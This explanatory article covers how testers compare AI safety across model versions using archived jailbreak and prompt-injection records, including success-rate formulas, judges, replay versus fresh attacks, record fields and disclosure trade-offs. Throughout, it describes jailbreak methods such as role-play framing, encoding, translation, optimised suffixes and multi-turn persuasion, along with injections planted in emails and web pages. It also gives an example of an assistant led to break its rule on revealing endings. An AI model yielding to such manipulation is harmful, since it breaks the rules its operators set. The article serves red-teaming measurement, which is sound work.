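# Comparing AI safety evaluations across model versions with archived attack records

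## What archived attacks are used for

Adversarial testing of an AI model, often called red teaming, is the practice of trying to make the model do what its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. Developers test their own models this way before release, and outside researchers continue afterwards. Many of these testers keep an *archive* of *attack records*, each containing an attack, the model's response and a decision on whether the attack worked. When a new version of the model comes out, testers can rerun the attacks that worked on the old version and count how many still work. Whether a low count is evidence of a safer model depends on what the testers wanted to know, how language models work and how people test them.

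### Attacks, judges and success rates

The *target model* is the model under attack, together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any filters on its inputs and outputs, and the parameters that control how it generates text. A *harmful goal* is what the attacker wants from the model, such as a phishing email. An *attack attempt* is one adversarial input or conversation that a tester uses on the target model to pursue a harmful goal.

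Models usually refuse a plain request for a phishing email. A *jailbreak* is an input reworked to get past the refusal, by wrapping the request in a role-play, encoding it, translating it into a language in which the model has had little safety training, or arguing at length that it is legitimate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight models for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, separates the harm from the technique. Any technique can be used with any kind of harmful request, so the same role-play can carry a request about weapons or about fraud.

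In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants a hostile instruction in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads the material while working for a user may follow it. Success is harder to define for these attacks. WASP, a test of web-browsing agents that Maple and colleagues review, distinguishes between an agent that only abandons the user's task and one that finishes what the attacker wanted.

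A *judge* then decides whether each attempt succeeded, and that decision is the *verdict*. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the response for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model with written criteria. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the verdict only stands in for what testers want to know, which is whether the response actually breaks the relevant policy or law. A judge can miss a violation or report one that didn't occur.

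The *attack success rate* summarises the verdicts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, defined it for a harmful goal *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *N* attack inputs, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the target model's response to one of them, and the judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Ten successes from 50 inputs make 20%. Other researchers count goals instead of attempts, so that one success in many tries is enough, and the same responses then yield a higher figure. The formula also makes plain how much besides the model goes into the number. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe the rate as a joint product of the judge, the settings of the attack and the settings of the target model, and a change in any of these can move it.

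### Chance and access

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Before the conversion, the software divides the scores by a number called the *temperature*. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one leading to a refusal with a score of 2 and one leading to compliance with a score of 0. The probability of refusal is about 88% at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, so the model in this example would refuse every time.

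A stored refusal records only one response, and an attacker who repeats the request may get a harmful one even if the probability on each attempt is small. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small early model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, a judge built on the Qwen3 model counted half the requests as successes. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all of them, although some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

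Access to the model also matters. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the same model years later. A *hosted model* stays on the provider's computers, and users who send it text cannot see whether the provider has changed the weights, the filters or the serving software. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose Llama-3-70B, a downloadable model, as their judge over GPT-4, a hosted one, partly because GPT-4 could change. The two agreed with human experts about equally often (90.7% and 90.3% of the time). After the researchers released their stored attacks, the success rate of one family, which appends machine-optimised text to a request, fell to about 5% on OpenAI's hosted GPT models. They attributed the fall to safety patches, which is a likely explanation, but they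 could not check it from outside.

An evaluator who has downloaded the weights of both the old and new versions of a model can run them side by side. The old version of a hosted model may no longer be available, which leaves only its archived records to compare with the new version.

### Three questions for one archive

The narrowest use of archived attacks is to check whether a new target model still has a known vulnerability. Testers do this by *replay*, which means sending stored inputs to it unchanged. Software teams do the same when they re-run a test that once exposed a bug. The result applies only to the replayed inputs and perhaps to close variants.

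An archive of attacks on earlier models cannot show whether the new version is safer overall, because that depends on the attacks people will try next, including those that nobody had reason to try on the old version. A *fresh attack*, in which the tester reruns the attack method to search for new inputs against the present target model, comes closer to measuring overall safety, but its result applies only to that method.

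Results can also differ between model versions because the measurement itself has changed. A team may have replaced its judge, tightened its definition of success or switched to a stronger model to write the attacks. An archive is most useful for the first two changes, because the stored responses stay fixed. If a second judge gives different verdicts on them, the difference comes from the judging.

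A hypothetical example shows how replaying archived attacks and running fresh ones can give different results. A developer has 100 stored inputs, all role-play jailbreaks that worked on version 1 of its model, and runs every test at temperature zero to remove random variation. When it replays the inputs on version 2, only four work, so the new version resists nearly all of these known attacks. The developer then runs a fresh attack on 100 harmful goals against each version, with the same method, budget and judge. The attack succeeds on 20 goals with version 1 and 30 with version 2, so the new version is more vulnerable to this method. The developer later finds that it changed judges between the original tests and the replay. When the new judge scores the stored responses from version 1, it confirms only 70 of the 100 successes. Under the new judge, successes therefore fell from 70 to 4, and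 30 points of the apparent drop from 100 came from the change of judge. Reporting only the first replay result would be misleading, even though the figures were accurate.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found much the same pattern in real models. Mitra used an automated search to build collections of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Gemma, a family of downloadable models from Google, and then replayed each collection on the other generations. Collections built against other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 in only 4.5% to 6.7% of cases. A search aimed at Gemma 3 itself reached 33.7%, compared with 19.0% for the same search on its predecessor, Gemma 2. Anyone who took the replay figures for a measure of overall safety would have ranked the two generations in the wrong order. (Mitra ran three searches per model, too few for statistical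 significance, but every search on Gemma 3 scored higher than every search on Gemma 2.)

The low replay figures also don't show that Google repaired anything. Attacks built against the three later generations seldom worked on Gemma 1 either, succeeding 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, and nobody could have patched Gemma 1 against attacks on its successors. These attacks seem to work mainly on the model they were developed against, so a stored attack may fail on a new version because the weakness was repaired or simply because the model is different.

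The third question also arose in this study. In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. In the second, the response also had to contain harmful content. The success rate for Gemma 3 fell from 68.7% to 33.7%, although the model had not changed.

The second and third questions are harder to separate in other work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same harmful goals with the same panel of judges. Attacks succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against the newest model, Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8. But Franco replaced the model that writes the attacks between the two rounds of testing, which may explain part of the difference between the two Fable models.

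According to a general rule from Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared only if the quantities they measure are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding more patients would not fix that trial. Comparing the result of a fresh attack on the old version with the result of a replay on the new one is the same kind of mistake, and a larger archive would not fix it either.

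### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Research on scientific method has several terms for the ways a result can hold up, but their definitions vary. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists many overlapping terms with conflicting definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that awards badges to papers with checked materials, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records.

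Under the current definitions in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, researchers *repeat* a result when they obtain it again themselves. An independent group *reproduces* the result when it uses the original authors' materials, and *replicates* it when it uses materials it developed itself. According to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), the US National Academies distinguish the last two terms in nearly the same way, using "reproducing" for work with the original data and code and "replicating" for work with new data and similar methods.

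The first use of an archive is to repeat a measurement. If the same team measures the same target model twice and gets 12% and then 17%, a five-point gap between two versions means little. In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability is the precision a measurement achieves under stated conditions, which makes it a property of the measurement rather than of the thing measured.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well published attack results reproduce. The team had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 using official code and eight from the paper's text alone, and ran each one as closely as possible under the conditions of its original paper. On average, the rebuilt attacks came within 0.26 percentage points of the published success rates. This average somewhat overstates how well the attacks reproduced, because overshoots and undershoots cancel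 and because only attacks that fell more than ten points short got an extra round of repair. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. So when the figures for two model versions come from different papers, a five-point difference between them is no larger than the gap that rebuilding an attack can produce on a single version.

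Replication is a harder test, and a claim that passes it is better supported. The claim that newer models are not always more robust has some loose support from replication. Mitra reached this conclusion by testing Google's models with an evolutionary search, and Franco reached it by testing Anthropic's models with different attack methods and judges. The two studies have different weaknesses.

### From open attack sets to guarded ones

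Shared collections are fairly recent. AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions from 2023, made large-scale testing popular, as Fang and colleagues recount, but attacks were harder to obtain because many researchers withheld their inputs and websites where users had shared jailbreaks went offline. Mazeika and colleagues also counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They found that one neglected setting, the response length the tester allows, could change the success rate by up to 30%, and concluded that comparisons across papers were effectively meaningless. In February 2024 they introduced HarmBench to address this, with a fixed list of 510 harmful goals and a common procedure, and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

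JailbreakBench followed in April 2024 with fewer goals (100) and a public archive of "jailbreak artefacts": each attack's inputs, responses, verdicts and settings. The archive soon showed how attacks become less effective over time. A once popular role-play template succeeded on 90% of the goals with Vicuna, an open chat model, and on none with the GPT models. Chao and colleagues supposed that OpenAI had patched it. That may be right, but the template also failed on every goal with Meta's Llama 2, which a patch by OpenAI cannot explain.

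Both projects are now of historical interest, since the models they tested are several generations old. Later projects take different approaches. Fang and colleagues keep the attack methods runnable so that testers can use them on new models. *CART* (2026), a system for automated red teaming, draws on a bank of stored cases and labels each new test as a replay of a stored case, an adaptation of one, or independent of the bank. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts the "universal" jailbreaks that testers can find for each model and estimates the cost of finding one. A jailbreak is universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse.

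The biggest change since 2024 is in openness. Chao and colleagues published their attacks on the grounds that most of the attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and that developers could train on the stored inputs to make models safer. But once developers have trained on an archive, a good result on it shows only that they fixed those particular weaknesses, and is very little evidence of how the model will handle the next attack. Maple and colleagues withhold the inputs, templates and code of the MLCommons test, both to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to it. They publish pooled results (unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack) and keep the full records for authorised auditors. Outsiders therefore cannot replay the attacks on a later version, and must rely on MLCommons,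 or on a reviewer it has admitted, to tell them whether a given weakness has been fixed.

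## What an attack record must contain

A developer who only wants to fix a weakness may need an attack record with just an input and the word "success". Comparing model versions requires much more information. Suppose a library runs an assistant that recommends detective novels and is instructed not to give away endings, and a tester gets it to name the murderer. The table shows this attempt first as a bare record and then as a full one.

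| Field | Bare record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | – | Make the assistant reveal the ending of a named novel |
| Input | The tester's last message | Both of the tester's messages and the reply between them, word for word |
| Attack method | – | Role-play template 7, version 1.2, with the name of the model that varied its wording |
| Target model | – | Folio-2, release of 3 March |
| Provider and date | – | The developer's own service, 14 April, 10:32 |
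| System prompt | – | Full text, including the rule about endings |
| Sampling settings | – | Temperature 0.7, at most 400 tokens |
| Tools and environment | – | Catalogue search switched on, catalogue as of 1 April |
| Raw response | – | Full text, with a note that it ended normally |
| Number of tries | – | Third of five, the other four stored as well |
| Judge | – | Model judge, version 2, with its written criteria |
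| Verdict | Success | Success: the response names the murderer |
| Cause label | – | "Treats fiction as exempt from the rule", one reviewer's untested guess |

The library can use the bare record to send the same message to a new version of the assistant. But if the new version refuses, the library can't tell whether the model, its instructions, its settings or the standard of success has changed.

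### What each field is for

An attack record must contain the exact input, because nobody can replay the attack without it. An identification number is a poor substitute for the text. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared format for AI test results and use it to compare old runs of HELM, a public suite of language-model benchmarks, with their own reruns. In one test, the old and new runs each had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, yet no example had the same text in both. HELM numbered examples by their position, and an update to a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows from which it drew them. In a conversation, the input also includes the model's earlier replies, since a last message such as "go on" means nothing without them.

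To run a fresh attack on the new model version, a tester needs the attack method, its version and its budget. The method's name alone may not identify it fully. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a platform with more than 450 ways of rewriting a prompt. Some follow a fixed rule, such as an encoding, and always give the same output for the same prompt. Others use a language model, so the same named method can produce different inputs once that model changes.

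The helper model also matters because it can overlap with a target. In the MLCommons test, one attack used a small Qwen model to generate its prompts, and a compressed copy of the same model, under a slightly different name, was among the eight targets. This may have made the target look weaker than it is. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after the tests had run. They calculated that leaving the attack out would not change the target's grade, and for the next release they plan to check candidate targets against a recorded list of helper models.

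An attack record must contain the exact model identifier, the provider and the date. A product name often doesn't show which release gave the response. The provider matters because the same weights can behave differently on different companies' systems, and the date lets a tester compare the result with later changes in a hosted model. Providers also withdraw models. MLCommons lost two of its ten chosen targets when the company hosting them changed its catalogue.

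The record must also include the system prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. If the library adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions between two tests, any drop in successful attacks may be due to that sentence. For a prompt injection, the environment contains the attack itself, so the record must include the web page or email in which the tester planted the instruction.

Storing each response lets a second judge rescore it and lets people catch absurd verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study by Huang and colleagues in which the judge counted some replies as harmful although they contained only markers for an unknown word or the end of the text. Huang's team could filter these out because it had the replies.

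The same study illustrates why the number of tries matters. Huang and colleagues reported that their method of varying the sampling settings succeeded on 89% of harmful goals, compared with 31% for a rival method that appends machine-optimised text. But their method drew 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival method drew only one. An input with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

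Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to know how much of the advantage came from the extra tries. They could not tell from existing logs, so they ran a new experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They conclude that flawed comparisons often cannot be repaired afterwards unless the testers logged their data in very fine detail. They were able to run new tests because Llama 2 is downloadable, but a tester cannot do this if the old target was a hosted model that is no longer available.

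A logged setting is also weaker evidence than the responses themselves. In another HELM test, the settings specified five responses per question, but Batzner and colleagues found that the official file held only one when they compared it with their own run.

The remaining fields concern interpretation. Each verdict must include the judge's name, version and criteria, or a change of judge will look like a change in the model. Each cause label must include its evidence and the name of whoever assigned it, because the label is a hypothesis about the model that someone may want to test later. Without a cause label, a developer can still count successes by technique but can't tell whether a repair fixed the underlying weakness.

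### Failed attempts and invalid runs

An archive should include failed attempts. Suppose the library's tester made 40 attempts on the old version and eight worked. If the archive holds only those eight, replaying them can show that some have stopped working, but not that any of the other 32 have started to, and those are the regressions the library most needs to find. Calculating the success rate also requires all 40 attempts. An archive of successes alone biases the comparison in the new version's favour even if nothing has changed.

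An attempt counts as failed only if the target model had a proper chance to respond and the judge found no success, so a timeout or a crash doesn't count. Politis and Pappas (2026) write in *LLM-Attack Suite*, a framework for testing privacy attacks, that "an execution failure is not a negative attack result." Their software reports a threat as unmeasured if no valid test of it ran.

Confusing timeouts with refusals can create a false regression. Suppose 100 attempts on version 1 of a model give 20 successes, 60 refusals and 20 timeouts, while 100 attempts on version 2 give 25 successes, 75 refusals and no timeouts. A tester who counts timeouts as failed attacks will report a rise from 20% to 25%, but the success rate among completed attempts is 25% for both versions. Excluding timeouts can also bias the rate, because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals and may time out more often.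 If all 20 timed-out attempts would have succeeded, the rate for version 1 would be 40%. The best remedy is to rerun those attempts. If that is no longer possible, the tester should report the number of timeouts and give the rate for version 1 as a range from 20% to 40%.

Empty replies are harder to classify. A provider's filter may have blocked a harmful response, which means the attack failed, or the software may have lost the text. Batzner and colleagues found a case of lost text in HELM's official results for Pythia, a downloadable model, on a reasoning test. The stored responses were empty and had scores of zero, but the model produced text when they ran it themselves. Older files showed that the model had originally responded too, but each response began with a line break, and HELM was set to cut the text at the first line break. In a jailbreak test, the same fault would make a model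 look perfectly safe. A record should therefore include the reason the response ended and the untrimmed text.

Software written for ordinary benchmarks can fail to separate these categories. In the Every Eval Ever format, the error field covers refusals, timeouts and failures of the provider's interface. That is reasonable in a mathematics test, where all three leave a question unanswered, but in a safety test a refusal is a valid result and usually the desired one. The project's converter for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program, enters a score of 0 and marks the answer incorrect if it finds no numerical score. In a test where 1 means a successful attack, this rule would record every missing verdict as a failed attack.

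The attack prompt can also be faulty before it reaches the target, for example when an encoding leaves out half of the request. MLCommons discards such prompts and replaces them with valid ones from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the number of prompts constant but changes the mix of attacks, so anyone comparing two releases of the benchmark would need the list of replacements.

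### Formats in use

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, produces logs that contain much of the information listed in the table. According to Batzner and colleagues, these logs include the task, dataset, model, software package versions, generation settings, start time and a trace of each sample. Their project includes a converter for the logs, which carries over the tools, the limits on the run and the set-up of the agent's isolated environment. It also keeps the judge model's name and template if the log records them. It can replace a general name such as "gpt-4o-mini" with the dated release that responded, if the log contains it.

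The Every Eval Ever format stores all this in two linked files. The first records who carried out the run, on which model, with which settings and with what scores. The second is optional and has an entry for each test item with the input, the response or full conversation, the score and any error. Nobody may alter a record once the repository has accepted it. A correction becomes a new record with a link to the old one, and a withdrawn record stays in place with a notice. An attack archive could handle re-judging the same way, by adding the new verdict beside the old one.

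The format's main weakness for comparison over time is how much it leaves optional. It requires the record's creation date but not the test date, so a result copied in 2026 from a 2024 paper may carry only the later date. Generation settings are also optional. Batzner and colleagues made this choice so that the repository could accept older, incomplete results, and they preferred a visible gap to an assumed default. In 98% of entries, the provider or platform that ran the model is missing or unknown. When each of the 31 source formats counts equally, only 23% of entries give the temperature. The format also has no dedicated field for the attack method or the root cause. Testers can put both in the free-form metadata, but two teams will probably describe them differently.

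Dheekonda and colleagues describe an attack platform from the company Dreadnode. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent assembles the attack, runs it and reports the outcome. The platform stores a *trace* of every attack, with the prompts, responses, scores, rewriting steps, timing and model identifiers. It uses the traces to produce *findings*, each describing one vulnerability. A finding contains the most successful prompt, the response, a score from 0 to 1, a severity level, the attack method, tags for several published risk frameworks and a link back to the trace.

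Findings help a developer decide what to repair first, but they are a poor basis for comparing versions because each one presents the best result of a search. The unsuccessful attempts remain in the trace. Severity also complicates comparison because it depends on the score and the type of goal, with cut-offs at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A human reviewer can also change it, and the platform logs the change. If Dreadnode moved a cut-off, the number of critical findings could fall without any change in the model, so an archive should keep the scores. The published list of trace contents omits the system prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the scoring software. The agent writes a Python script for each run, and storing it with the trace would probably preserve some of this information.

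LLM-Attack Suite sets stricter rules for its records, though it deals with a different kind of attack. It tests language models that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server, where an attacker tries to reconstruct the user's text from the numbers passing between them. Politis and Pappas describe an evaluation by eight components:

$$\mathcal{E} = (T, V, O, K, B, C, M, G)$$

*T* is the target, including the saved state of its weights. *V* is the attacker's position and privileges, *O* is what the attacker observes, *K* is what the attacker already knows, and *B* is the attacker's budget. *C* is the test data, *M* is the outcome measured, and *G* is the controls and the decision rule. The notation is useful beyond privacy attacks because it compactly defines a fair comparison between versions as one in which only *T* changes.

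The suite also protects its records against later changes. It stores a *hash* of each file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. A reviewer can check the files against their hashes, recompute the scores from the saved predictions, or generate the predictions again from inputs pinned to exact versions. Optional journals link each entry to the one before, so that reviewers can detect deleted or reordered entries. As Politis and Pappas acknowledge, a dishonest tester could recompute an unsigned chain from the beginning, so the protection depends on someone having kept the original hashes. A change to the set of attacks or the scoring rules gets a new version number, and the earlier results remain available.

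Some of these safeguards don't work for jailbreaks of hosted models. The suite's main attacks only read messages that the target has already sent, so testers can reuse one recording for many later attacks. But testing a new jailbreak requires a new response, so the tester needs access to the model. An outside tester also can't save or hash a hosted model's weights, so the nearest substitutes are the provider's name for the release and the date of the test.

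### Who may see the records

A complete attack record is also a set of instructions for repeating the attack, which is one reason MLCommons withholds its own records. For each model, it publishes an overall grade and the *resilience gap*, the difference between the share of safe responses to plain requests and the share under attack. It reports results for individual types of harm and attack only as averages across all eight models. It also publishes the stages, criteria and measured error rates of its judging process, but not the models and prompts that make up the judge, because developers could otherwise tune their models to satisfy it.

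Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. But child-safety experts told them that publishing individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to do so in future releases. It has held the results back because it can't yet give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

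Publishing attack records lets outsiders find errors. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had published with a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Chu's team had reported that jailbreaks on political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. If the prompts had been secret, readers would have had no reason to doubt the 80% figure. Outsiders found the faults in the HELM results in the same way, because HELM releases a record for each test item. MLCommons found and disclosed its own mistake with the Qwen model, but the public has no way to look for other mistakes.

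However, developers may train on whatever is public. Maple and colleagues cite the BenchRisk study, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life. Attacks on downloadable models are a further problem because the developer cannot fix copies that other people already have.

Controlled access can provide much of what publication offers. With the prompts, responses, human annotations and scoring records that MLCommons keeps, an authorised auditor can recompute the published figures, apply a different judge to the responses and check how MLCommons handled invalid runs. The average resilience gap fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. An auditor with permission to run the attacks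 could test the new models with the old attacks, score the old and new models' responses with the same judge, and see how much of the fall remains.

Controlled access excludes readers whom nobody thought to invite, and such readers found the errors in the two public datasets. Its usefulness also depends on how many people the owner admits and how independent they are. The outside scrutiny that MLCommons has reported for this release includes a review of the attack code by one of its own member organisations. Publishing a hash of the withheld archive on the day of the test would help a little. It would reveal none of the attacks, and any later auditor could use it to confirm that the records were still the ones MLCommons had used to calculate its results.

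## Three ways to repeat an old attack

An evaluator with an archive and a new model version can rescore the stored responses, send the stored inputs to the new version, or attack the new version from scratch. In HarmBench's notation, let *f*₁ be the old version, *f*₂ the new one and *c* the judge. The archive holds *N* inputs *xᵢ*, each with its goal *yᵢ* and the old version's response *rᵢ*.

*Re-judging* means scoring the stored responses again without querying any target model. Only the judge changes, from *c* to *c*′:

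$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{re-judging}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c'(r_i,\, y_i)$$

*Replay* keeps the inputs and replaces the old version with the new one:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_2(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In a *fresh attack*, the method *A* runs again with budget *B* and supplies new inputs *x′ᵢ*:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_2(x'_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad x'_i = A(f_2,\, y_i,\, B)$$

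The new version appears twice in the last formula because the method searches against it and the judge then scores its response. In a replay, the inputs come from a search against the old version.

| | Held fixed | Varies | Estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-judging | Inputs and the old version's responses | Judge or its criteria | How much the verdicts depend on the judge | Judging only, with no access to a target model |
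| Replay | Inputs, settings and judge | Target model | How often the new version fails on these particular inputs | One response per input and try, plus judging |
| Fresh attack | Goals, attack method, budget, settings and judge | Target model and inputs | How often this method succeeds against the new version | From one query per goal to hundreds of thousands, or the time of human testers, plus judging |

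*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, mentions a well-known automated attack at the top of that range. The attack makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a piece of text 20 tokens long.

A fresh attack may add little to a replay, because some methods write their prompts without using the target's responses. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, 16 write a single prompt for each goal, and only six revise their prompts in light of the target's responses. Running one of the 16 again produces prompts much like those already in the archive. To learn how the new version copes with an attacker who adapts, a tester needs a method that revises its prompts based on that version's responses.

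### Why replayed attacks stop working

Suppose the library has archived 50 inputs that made its assistant, Folio-2, give away an ending, and the next version, Folio-3, does so for only five of them. The drop has at least four possible explanations besides chance and changes of judge.

The library hopes the developer repaired the weakness, so that Folio-3 now applies the rule about endings inside a role-play as well as outside it.

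Another possibility is that the developer trained Folio-3 on the archived inputs, or added a filter that recognises them. Developers often receive archives for this purpose. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 people tried prompt injections on AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on downloadable ones. They could use these to train defences, while Gray Swan held back the rest for later tests, according to the organisers' summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). A replay of the full collection on one of those developers' next models will therefore mix attacks that the developer has seen with attacks that it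 hasn't.

The archived attacks may also have depended on quirks of Folio-2, as Mitra's replays between generations of Gemma suggested. Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks from its competition and replayed them on every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, describes the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The percentages may be too high, since participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. The asymmetry still complicates comparisons between versions, because if the new version is more robust, the archive consists of attacks on a weaker model, which are the least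 likely to carry over.

Finally, Folio-3 may have failed to follow the inputs at all. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found jailbreaks that nearly filled Mistral's context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Mistral, a small downloadable model, produced little or no output in response, which counted as harmless.

The library can distinguish between these explanations with further tests. It can reword the 50 inputs, check that the new wordings still work on Folio-2, and send them to Folio-3. If they succeed where the originals fail, the developer has probably blocked the exact inputs and left the weakness in place. A broader filter might block the rewordings too, so the library should also try attacks of the same kind that it never gave the developer. If Folio-3 resists the archived attacks but not these, it has learned to resist the specific attacks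 in the archive rather than that kind of attack in general.

Neither test rules out that the old attacks were tuned to Folio-2, because the rewordings and held-back attacks come from the same search as the old attacks. To check this, the library needs to run a new search against both versions with the same method and budget. If the search finds about as many successful attacks on Folio-3 as on Folio-2, the weakness is still there and only the inputs that expose it have changed.

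The library can check whether Folio-3 interprets the inputs correctly by sending harmless requests in the same form, such as asking the role-play detective to describe his office. If Folio-3 gives a garbled answer or ignores the role, the low replay figure is little evidence of safety. If it interprets the request correctly but refuses, the developer has probably blocked role-play in general, which protects the endings but makes the assistant worse for readers who enjoy role-play. The evidence for a real repair is strongest when the rewordings, the held-back attacks and the fresh attack all fail and the harmless role-plays still work.

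### Conversations and agents

Multi-turn attacks are harder to replay because the attacker wrote each message after reading the model's last reply. Suppose a tester asked Folio-2 to play a retired detective. Folio-2 agreed, the tester asked the detective how he had caught the murderer, and Folio-2 named the culprit.

The library could replay the whole transcript. Folio-3 would then receive both of the tester's messages, with Folio-2's agreement between them as if it were its own, and would write only the last reply. This gives the two versions the same conversation, but it may be one that Folio-3 would never have had. The chance that an attacker succeeds by this route is

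$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reaching the last turn}) \times P(\text{success at the last turn} \mid \text{the conversation so far})$$

and replaying the transcript estimates only the second factor. If Folio-3 would accept the role 20% of the time and, once in character, name the murderer half the time, an attacker would succeed in 10% of conversations. The transcript replay would give about 50%. It can also err in the other direction, because Folio-3 may be open to a route that the stored conversation never took.

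Sending only the first message avoids the borrowed reply. But it tests only whether Folio-3 agrees to play the detective, so the library can't compare the result with the archived verdict, which was about naming the murderer. The library could then send the tester's second message regardless of how Folio-3 replied. But if Folio-3 declined the role, that message would put its question to a character Folio-3 isn't playing.

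The remaining choice is to repeat the attacker's *policy*, which is whatever decides the next message from the conversation so far. This may be a fixed rule, a language model with instructions, or a person. The conversation is then one that Folio-3 could really have, and the attacker can try something else after a refusal. But this takes as much work as any new attack. It also requires records that a transcript lacks, including the attacking model's version, its instructions, the maximum number of turns and the rule for giving up. A human tester's policy can't be stored, and the same person may do better the second time because of practice.

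Agents add another difficulty because what they read depends on what they do. If Folio-3 searches the catalogue for a different title, the stored search results no longer match its query. Gray Swan's competition dealt with this by giving every model the same history up to the moment of attack. Each of its 41 scenarios opens with a prepared conversation of several turns, in which the attacker fills one gap, such as the body of an email. The agent then acts for a single turn, which may include several rounds of tool use. This live turn can still vary because a language model simulates some of the tools' outputs, while others are prepared in advance.

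This design works well for comparing versions, but it measures vulnerability at only one point in a conversation. Attackers in the competition could read the prepared conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. The results don't cover attackers who adjust their approach over several turns.

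### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A replayed attack is *fixed*, meaning that it stays the same whatever the new version does. An *adaptive* attack changes in response to the target. Several teams have measured how much this difference matters, mostly with prompt injections.

One of these tests, described in CAISI's *Technical Blog* in January 2025, involved two releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The October 2024 release resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded against it only 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the October release. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so that the attacks could not simply be fitted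 to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging settings.

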